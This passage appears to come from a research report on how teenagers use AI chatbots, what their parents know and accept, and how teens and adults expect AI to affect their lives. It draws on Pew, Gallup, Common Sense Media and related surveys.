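Records from teenagers' devices would be a better check on what parents believe than teenagers' own answers. Maheux and colleagues analyzed keyboard records from families in which a parent had installed a monitoring app, but did not compare them with what the parents believed. Such data are still unusual; according to the research review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, most studies of adolescents' AI use are one-time surveys, case reports or other work that relies on what people say about themselves.

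### What parents notice

In its published questions, Pew asks parents whether their teenager uses chatbots, but not what for. A mother who knows that her son does algebra with ChatGPT would correctly say yes, even if she doesn't know that he also asks it about his panic attacks. The 13-point gap may therefore understate how much parents miss. In RAND's November 2025 survey, most of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a paper on the survey, puts their number nationwide at about 5 million.

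*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compares what parents and teenagers write about AI companions on Reddit. The researchers searched posts from January 2023 to July 2026 in six forums for parents and two for teenagers, and found 139 relevant posts by parents and 1,489 by teenagers. They counted general assistants such as ChatGPT as companions when someone used them for company or support. After testing the categories by hand on a sample, they used an AI model to sort the posts by topic.

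| Topic | Parents' posts | Teenagers' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers getting emotional support or personal advice | 19% | 31% |
| Romantic or sexual interaction | 36% | 25% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 47% | 6% |
| Attachment and dependence as a risk | 16% | 19% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 5% | 27% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what parents can see. If a teenager chats for hours every night, a parent may notice tiredness or a light under the door. Sexual messages stand out if a parent reads the log. But a girl who complains to a chatbot about a fight with her best friend shows no such signs, and her messages look like any other conversation. If they are right, parents are most likely to miss the use that teenagers write about most.

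The explanation is plausible, but the Reddit posts exaggerate the contrast. Parents tend to post when something has alarmed them, and finding sexual messages is more alarming than finding a complaint about a friend. The teenagers were also not the children of the parents who posted. The 47% represents about 65 of only 139 posts from parents.

Parents may also disagree with specialists about the risk in what they do see. Berkane and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Yu and colleagues in which parents rated single events, such as a mention of suicide or flirting, as high risk. Experts in child development looked for patterns over time, which a parent who checks a phone once is unlikely to find.

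### How many parents talk about it

In Pew's survey, 54% of parents said they have talked with their teen about using chatbots, and 42% said they haven't. More parents reported these conversations than said their teen uses chatbots, so some must have raised the subject without knowing whether it applied to their teen.

McClain and colleagues found that better-off parents are more likely to have these conversations. They are also more likely to say that their teenager uses chatbots, but their teenagers are more likely to report using them, too.

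| Household income | Teens who say they use chatbots | Parents who say their teen does | Difference, in points | Parents who ever talk about chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 56% | 42% | 14 | 43% |
| $30,000 to $74,999 | 60% | 42% | 18 | 50% |
| $75,000 and over | 66% | 54% | 12 | 56% |

The gap between parents and teenagers is similar at every income level, and chance could easily explain the variation. The 13-point difference in conversations between the highest and lowest income groups is larger than its margin of error of about 8 points. This difference matters because teenagers in the poorest households are the most likely to do most of their schoolwork with chatbots.

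Young people give a similar figure for conversations with parents. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 57% of 13- to 17-year-olds said a parent had talked with them about using AI safely. The two questions differ, since a parent can talk about chatbots while saying little about safety. Among 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI every day, 34% had never talked with a parent about using it safely.

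A single conversation is enough to count as "ever" here, just as a single use is in the questions about use. Berkane and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which only about a fifth of parents had talked with their child about appropriate AI use in the previous six months, so many of Pew's 54% may have had one conversation a year ago. Still, these conversations have probably become more common since 2024, when 45% of the parents surveyed by Madden and colleagues had discussed generative AI with their teenager and 49% had not.

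### What parents would accept

Pew then asked whether parents would be okay with their teen using chatbots for each of the eight purposes on the teenagers' list. The table gives shares of all parents, including the 4% who were not asked because they had not heard of chatbots.

| Purpose | OK | Not OK | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for information | 79% | 6% | 11% |
| Fun or entertainment | 69% | 11% | 16% |
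| Create or edit images or videos | 66% | 14% | 15% |
| Summarize an article, book or video | 64% | 19% | 13% |
| Get help with schoolwork | 58% | 23% | 15% |
| Get news | 50% | 24% | 21% |
| Casual conversation | 28% | 45% | 23% |
| Get emotional support or advice | 18% | 58% | 20% |

Emotional support is the only use that most parents reject. Parents are also unusually unsure about it, as they are about casual conversation and news. Pew asked parents the question regardless of whether their teenager uses chatbots, so it is hypothetical for many of them. The phrase "emotional support or advice" is also as vague here as it was in the question for teenagers. A father who says no may be imagining a suicidal child confiding in a chatbot, when his son has only asked one how to apologize to a teammate.

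For every purpose, the share of parents who accept teenagers using chatbots is larger than the share of teenagers who have done so. The difference is only 4 points for schoolwork (58% of parents and 54% of teenagers) and 6 for emotional support (18% and 12%). These totals don't show whether the teenagers who have used chatbots for emotional support have parents who accept it.

Parents are less tolerant of AI in schoolwork when the question sounds more like cheating. In the survey that Common Sense Media released on March 9, 2026, most parents said that using AI in school assignments is unacceptable and should have consequences, while most of the young people called it innovative and said adults should encourage it. Pew's phrase, "get help with schoolwork," could mean having a chatbot explain a fraction, while "using AI in school assignments" suggests that the student hands in some of the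 chatbot's writing, so a parent could approve of the first and object to the second.

Not all parents dislike friendly chatbots. Kim and colleagues had adolescents and parents choose between a chatbot that talks like a friend and a "transparent" one that makes clear it is a machine. Most of both groups chose the friendly one (67% of adolescents and 53% of parents), though parents were about twice as likely as adolescents to choose the transparent one (29%, compared with 14%). More than half of the parents had used a companion app such as Replika, so they were probably more comfortable with chatbots than most parents.

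### Who accepts emotional support

Parents with higher incomes are more accepting of most uses, but for emotional support the pattern reverses.

| Parents | Information | Fun | Casual conversation | Emotional support or advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household income under $30,000 | 67% | 55% | 28% | 30% |
| $30,000 to $74,999 | 70% | 59% | 22% | 16% |
| $75,000 and over | 83% | 73% | 30% | 18% |
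| White | 79% | 72% | 28% | 17% |
| Black | 82% | 71% | 32% | 27% |
| Hispanic | 74% | 60% | 22% | 18% |

The 12-point gap between the lowest and highest incomes is well above its margin of error of about 7 points. The poorest households differ from everyone else, but acceptance doesn't fall steadily as income rises. The poorest are also the only group in the table in which more parents accept chatbot use for emotional support than for casual conversation, which a general ease with chatbots would not explain.

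Parents who can't afford a therapist may see a chatbot as better than nothing, while those who can may see it as a poor substitute. This is a guess, because Pew did not ask parents for their reasons. Pew also has not published how many teenagers at each income level have sought emotional support from a chatbot, so it is unclear whether teenagers do this more often at the income levels where more parents accept it.

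Black parents are more accepting of chatbots for emotional support than White or Hispanic parents, and Black teenagers are also the most likely to have sought it. Parents may be passing on their attitudes, or both generations may be responding to the same difficulty in finding care. Black parents are also more accepting of chatbots for news (65%, compared with 51% of Hispanic and 47% of White parents) and for summaries. As with the teenagers, the racial and income patterns may partly reflect the same families.

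Fathers are more likely than mothers to accept teens using chatbots for entertainment (74% and 64%) and casual conversation (33% and 24%), but 18% of each group accept their use for emotional support. Parents under 50 are somewhat more likely to accept use for emotional support than those 50 and over (20% and 13%).

### Do rules and conversations change anything?

Most strategies that parents described on Reddit rely on control. Berkane and colleagues found restriction, such as deleting an app, in 39% of parents' posts and supervision, such as reading the chats, in 37%. Only 3% mentioned using the chatbot with the child. Restriction and supervision can catch sexual messages or long hours of use, but they do little about a teenager who quietly depends on a chatbot for comfort. ChatGPT's parental controls, which don't show parents the conversations, have a similar limit.

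Monitoring doesn't prevent everything it might reveal, either. The Aura records included sexual role-play even though the young people's parents had installed the app. Such role-play might have been more common without the app, but the study had no unmonitored group for comparison.

There is more research on parental rules for social media, and its results seem to conflict. Project MYST, Meta's internal survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, became public when a lawyer cited it in a Los Angeles trial. ProPakistani (2026) reports that family factors had "little association" with how attentive teenagers said they were to their social media use, and that parents and teenagers agreed on this. The American Bazaar concludes that parental controls and household rules make little difference to compulsive use.

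Gallup, by contrast, found that teenagers spend much less time on social media if their parents supervise them, limit screen time and have a strong relationship with them. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *How parenting and self control mediate the link between social media use*, young people with such parents, or with more self-control, are far less likely to spend four or more hours a day on social media. Heavy users had worse mental health overall, but not when compared with young people who had similar parenting and self-control.

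Both results could be right, because they measure different things. Taking a teenager's phone away at ten o'clock reduces the hours she spends on it but does not make her better at putting it down herself. Neither survey shows cause and effect. Parents often make rules after a problem appears, which would make the rules look less effective than they are, but teenagers with good self-control are easier to supervise, which would make rules look more effective than they are. Rules about hours may also matter less for chatbots, since even brief use can replace a student's own work.

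There is less evidence on conversations between parents and children about AI. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 59% of young people who use AI had talked with a parent about AI safety, compared with 36% of those who don't. This is more likely because parents bring up safety once they notice their child using AI than because the talks encourage use.

Madden and colleagues report a more encouraging link between discussing AI in class and checking its answers. Among teenagers who had used AI for assignments, 55% of those whose class had discussed it checked its answers against other sources, compared with 43% of the rest. But 15- to 18-year-olds were also much more likely to check than 13- and 14-year-olds (55% and 35%), so age could account for part of the link if older students had more of these discussions.

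Berkane and colleagues advise parents to talk with their children about how they use chatbots instead of relying on monitoring. Amber Childs, a psychologist at Yale, similarly told CBS News that parents should ask with curiosity and not just give warnings. Nobody has shown that these conversations change how teenagers use chatbots, but they could help parents learn what their children are doing. Among young chatbot users who had seen something they felt was wrong for their age, only 33% told Common Sense Media that they had gone to a trusted adult the last time it happened.

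## What teens expect AI to do to their lives and to society

Students who talk with their parents about AI are more likely to have discussed its possible effects than the rules at home. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29, and 59% of those still in school had discussed AI with their parents. Among those who had, 83% had talked about how AI might affect the world, 79% about the risk of relying on it too much, and 51% about the rules at home.

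Pew asked all 1,458 teenagers whether "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on society over the next 20 years" would be positive, negative or an equal mix of both. It then asked the same question about AI's impact on "you, personally."

| Answer | Society | Them personally |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 11% | 11% |
| Somewhat positive | 20% | 25% |
| Equally positive and negative | 34% | 32% |
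| Somewhat negative | 18% | 12% |
| Very negative | 8% | 3% |
| Not sure | 8% | 17% |

36% of teenagers expect AI to be good for them and 15% expect it to be bad. They are more evenly split on society, at 31% and 26%. McClain and colleagues say in their subtitle that more teens think AI will be positive for them than negative, which is true, but positive answers fell short of a majority on both questions. The results are also easy to present selectively because many teens expect equal amounts of good and harm. One could report that 65% of teenagers expect AI to do society at least as much good as harm, or that 60% expect at least as much harm as good.

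### Better for me than for everyone

The 11-point gap between the two negative figures is too large to be due to chance. Some of it could reflect uncertainty rather than optimism, since twice as many teenagers were unsure how AI would affect them as were unsure how it would affect society. But the gap remains among teenagers who gave an opinion, of whom 18% expect AI to be bad for them and 28% expect it to be bad for society.

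People tend to be hopeful about their own lives. In a 1980 study, Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events, such as owning a home or getting divorced, with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought they were more likely to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones, which can't be true of a whole class. Gallup's *Walton Family Foundation Gen Z Research* (2026) describes young people today as generally optimistic about the future, although 40% of students don't feel prepared for it.

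Teenagers could be right to expect a better future for themselves than for society. If AI put one worker in ten out of a job by 2045, everyone could rightly call that bad for society, even though nine in ten workers had kept their jobs. A boy who plans to become an electrician may expect to keep his job while others lose theirs. Pew did not ask teenagers to compare their prospects with other people's, so the gap between their expectations for themselves and for society doesn't show that they are too optimistic.

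The order of the questions may also have affected the gap. Teenagers answered about society first, and the 57% who gave a positive or negative answer then had to type their main reason before answering about themselves. A girl who had just written that AI takes people's jobs might have become gloomier about her own future, which would make the gap look too small. Or she might have taken the word "And" in the question about herself as a hint that Pew wanted a different answer, which would make the gap look too large.

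A February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults suggests that typing out reasons did not create the gap. Pew asked the adults nearly identical questions in the same order, but did not ask for reasons in between (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The gap was similar, with 40% expecting AI to be bad for society and 31% expecting it to be bad for them personally. To measure the effect of question order, Pew would have to ask a random half of the sample about themselves first.

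### What teenagers wrote

Pew asked the 470 teenagers who were positive about AI's effect on society and the 354 who were negative to give the main reason for their view, then sorted the typed answers into categories. An answer could fall into more than one category, as one girl's presumably did when she wrote that AI "makes people lazy and takes away jobs."

| Reasons AI will be good for society | Share of 470 positive teens | Reasons AI will be bad for society | Share of 354 negative teens |
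|---|---|---|---|
| Makes life better or easier | 30% | Overreliance, loss of critical thinking or creativity | 34% |
| Good for learning or getting information | 20% | Job loss | 25% |
| More efficient or productive | 19% | Misinformation, can't tell what is real | 13% |
| Good for jobs and work | 8% | Misuse, or AI as a threat | 13% |
| Technology is evolving | 8% | Loss of the human factor | 6% |
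| Good for students and schools | 6% | Harm to the environment | 6% |
| Better health or health care | 5% | Bad for students and schools | 5% |

Some teenagers look forward to nearly the same thing that others fear. One boy was pleased that AI would answer the hardest questions, with "No need for research!" A girl wrote that AI "destroys young people's minds and brains." The experiments on schoolwork give her worry some support, at least when students let a chatbot do the work they are supposed to learn from.

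These percentages are shares of small groups. Of the 26% of teenagers who were negative, 34% wrote about overreliance or lost thinking and creativity, which is about 9% of all teenagers. Those who wrote about job loss make up between 6% and 7% of all teenagers. Pew did not ask for reasons from the largest group, the teenagers who expect equal amounts of good and harm, though many of them probably have the same worries. The margin of error for the 354 negative teenagers is about 6 points for the most common answers, so overreliance could have ranked ahead of job loss by chance.

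People also mention fewer worries when they have to come up with them than when a survey asks about each one. In Gallup's survey, 42% of young people said AI would hurt their ability to think carefully about information. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 55% of US adults in a May 2026 poll were not confident that people will keep the ability to think critically. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Teenagers might well give similar answers if asked directly.

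Few teenagers wrote about the harms that lawmakers have focused on. Only 2% of the negative group mentioned damage to relationships and 1% mentioned mental health, or roughly ten teenagers altogether. By contrast, 69% of the adults in Rainie and Anderson's poll said AI would weaken bonds between people. But the adults were answering a direct question about this, while Pew asked teenagers only for their main reason, so a teenager who wrote about jobs may also worry about friendships.

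### AI against people paid to do the job

Pew also asked teenagers whether AI "today" would do six kinds of work better than, worse than or about as well as people who do that work for a living.

| Task | AI would do worse | AI would do better | About the same | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a hiring decision | 47% | 15% | 14% | 23% |
| Make a medical diagnosis | 38% | 22% | 14% | 25% |
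| Write a song | 37% | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| Drive someone from one place to another | 36% | 22% | 20% | 20% |
| Provide customer service | 33% | 32% | 18% | 17% |
| Teach a skill | 26% | 34% | 24% | 16% |

Teaching is the only task on which more teenagers favor AI than favor people, and 58% think AI would do it at least as well. This may be partly because more than half of teenagers have used a chatbot for schoolwork, while few have applied for many jobs or been rejected by an AI program. Hiring also requires judging people, which teenagers may not want to leave to a machine even if it makes fewer mistakes.

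Researchers can measure driving and diagnosis, though no test can settle which songs are better. Waymo, a robotaxi company with the same owner as Google, studied 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in four US cities through January 2025. Its researchers estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo was judging its own product, and it compared its cars with drivers in general, not with the professionals Pew asked about. The result is also weak evidence about icy country roads. But the 36% of teenagers who expected AI to drive worse were probably too pessimistic about city streets where robotaxis already operate.

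AI has done very well at diagnosing written cases. In June 2025, Microsoft researchers tested an AI system and 21 doctors on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, letting both ask questions and order tests before deciding. The best version of the system got 85.5% right, and the doctors averaged about 20%. But the doctors could not look anything up or consult a colleague, as they would at work, and the cases were much harder than most patients' cases.

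An Oxford study of about 1,300 people in Britain found a weakness that such tests miss. Chatbots given a full written description of a medical problem named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. When people had to describe the same problem to a chatbot themselves and use its help to identify a condition, they succeeded only about a third of the time, no better than people without a chatbot. So a teenager who says that AI would diagnose worse than a doctor could be right about a sick person using a chatbot at home, even if they are wrong about exams. All three studies used AI systems from before Pew's survey, and models have improved considerably since then.

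### Boys are more hopeful than girls

Boys and girls use chatbots at nearly the same rate and for much the same purposes, but boys are more optimistic about AI. McClain and colleagues report that 41% of boys and 30% of girls think AI will be good for them personally, while 35% of boys and 27% of girls think it will be good for society. Both gaps are larger than the margin of error for the difference, which is about 6.5 points.

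Boys also rate AI's present abilities higher on three of the six tasks. They are more likely to say it would do better than people at customer service (36% of boys and 27% of girls), driving (27% and 19%) and teaching a skill (37% and 31%). Pew found no difference on diagnosis, songwriting and hiring.

Girls and boys use chatbots about equally, so lack of experience can't easily explain why girls are less positive. Work can't fully explain the gap either, because it is almost the same size among adults. Gottfried and colleagues found that 29% of men and 17% of women expect AI to be good for them. Women were more likely than men to be negative (33% vs. 27%) or unsure (22% vs. 16%). For teens, McClain and colleagues published only the positive answers by gender, so it is unclear whether girls are more worried than boys or just less certain.

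Men and women may differ in how they use chatbots even when equal shares use them. Among adults, 27% of men and 20% of women use one daily, and men are more likely to say chatbots help their productivity. In research on other technologies, women have often rated risks higher than men have. If this tendency is the main reason for the gap, the gap may have little to do with AI itself.

### The most hopeful age group next to the least hopeful

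Adults are much more pessimistic than teenagers about AI's impact, and young adults are the most pessimistic. The table combines the teenagers' answers with the February results by age from Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026).

| Age | Good for society | Bad for society | Good for them | Bad for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 17 (fall 2025) | 31% | 26% | 36% | 15% |
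| 18 to 29 (February 2026) | 14% | 48% | 20% | 37% |
| 30 to 49 (February 2026) | 17% | 39% | 26% | 30% |
| 50 to 64 (February 2026) | 18% | 38% | 24% | 28% |
| 65 and over (February 2026) | 15% | 35% | 17% | 28% |

Adults under 30 are 22 percentage points more likely than teenagers to expect AI to harm society, and the gap is the same for expecting it to harm them personally. The margin of error for each difference is about 5 points. Despite these fears, 66% of young adults use chatbots, about the same share as teenagers.

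The gap in results could mean that people in their twenties see AI differently from teenagers, or that everyone's opinion worsened in the four months between the surveys.

### Have views soured?

Young adults have become more worried. In Pew's yearly surveys, the share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 47% in 2025 to 55% in June 2026. Gallup found a similar change among 14- to 29-year-olds. According to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the share who say AI makes them excited fell from 36% to 22% in a year, with excitement falling even among daily users, and the share who say it makes them angry rose from 22% to 31%.

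At that pace, four months would account for only about 3 to 5 of the 22 points. The estimate is rough, because concern, excitement and a 20-year forecast are different things, and opinion might have dropped suddenly over the winter. But adults already had low expectations well before Pew surveyed the teenagers, so they probably didn't lose much optimism that winter. In a 2024 Pew survey, 17% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (The Next Web, 2026). In February 2026, 16% expected a positive effect on society.

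It is less clear whether teenagers themselves have become more negative about AI. Walsh (2026), in *Frustration, Skepticism*, points out that the Gallup report did not separate school students from older members of Gen Z when it described the change in feelings. Excitement may have fallen equally at every age, or mostly among people in their twenties.

Gallup published one comparison of the two groups from the same survey. The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of school students and 83% of Gen Z adults think AI tools for completing tasks faster are likely to make learning harder. A change in mood between surveys can't explain this 9-point gap, which is larger than its margin of error of about 6 points. The gap is still much smaller than Pew's 22 points, and most school students share at least this one worry with the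 older group.

Zach Hrynowski, the Gallup researcher who led the study, told Axios that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest about AI, and suggested that its effect on entry-level jobs may be the reason. A 23-year-old may be competing with AI for a first job, while a 16-year-old mostly uses it for free help with homework. Among employed members of Gen Z, the share who think AI's risks at work outweigh its benefits rose from 37% to 48% in a year.

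Few young adults say they have lost a job to AI, though. In a poll of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, 3% said this had happened to them and 24% knew somebody it had affected (Talev, 2026, *Youth poll*). If jobs explain the difference between teenagers and young adults, fears and stories from friends probably matter more than personal experience.

Differences between Pew's two surveys may also have contributed. Just before the forecast questions, teenagers read a one-sentence explanation of AI. Adults got no explanation. Instead, Pew asked them to name the first kind of AI that came to mind, and 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. The teenagers also came from a different panel and took part only if a parent agreed. These differences could shift the results by a few points but are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

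The evidence therefore suggests that teenagers and people in their twenties really do differ, and that views becoming more negative over time explain a smaller part of the gap. Gallup could test this without another survey by publishing separate 2025 and 2026 figures for how its school students feel about AI. Pew could split its 723 adults under 30 into younger and older groups. If 18- to 20-year-olds answer much like the teenagers, views probably become more negative as people leave school and look for work. If they answer like 28-year-olds, a change in mood over time or a difference between the surveys becomes a more likely explanation, because 17-year-olds are only a year or so younger.

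The clearest test would be to ask people aged 13 to 29 the same questions in the same week, and to repeat the survey every year. Following the same teenagers into their twenties would also show whether they grow more pessimistic about AI with age or remain more hopeful than people a few years older.
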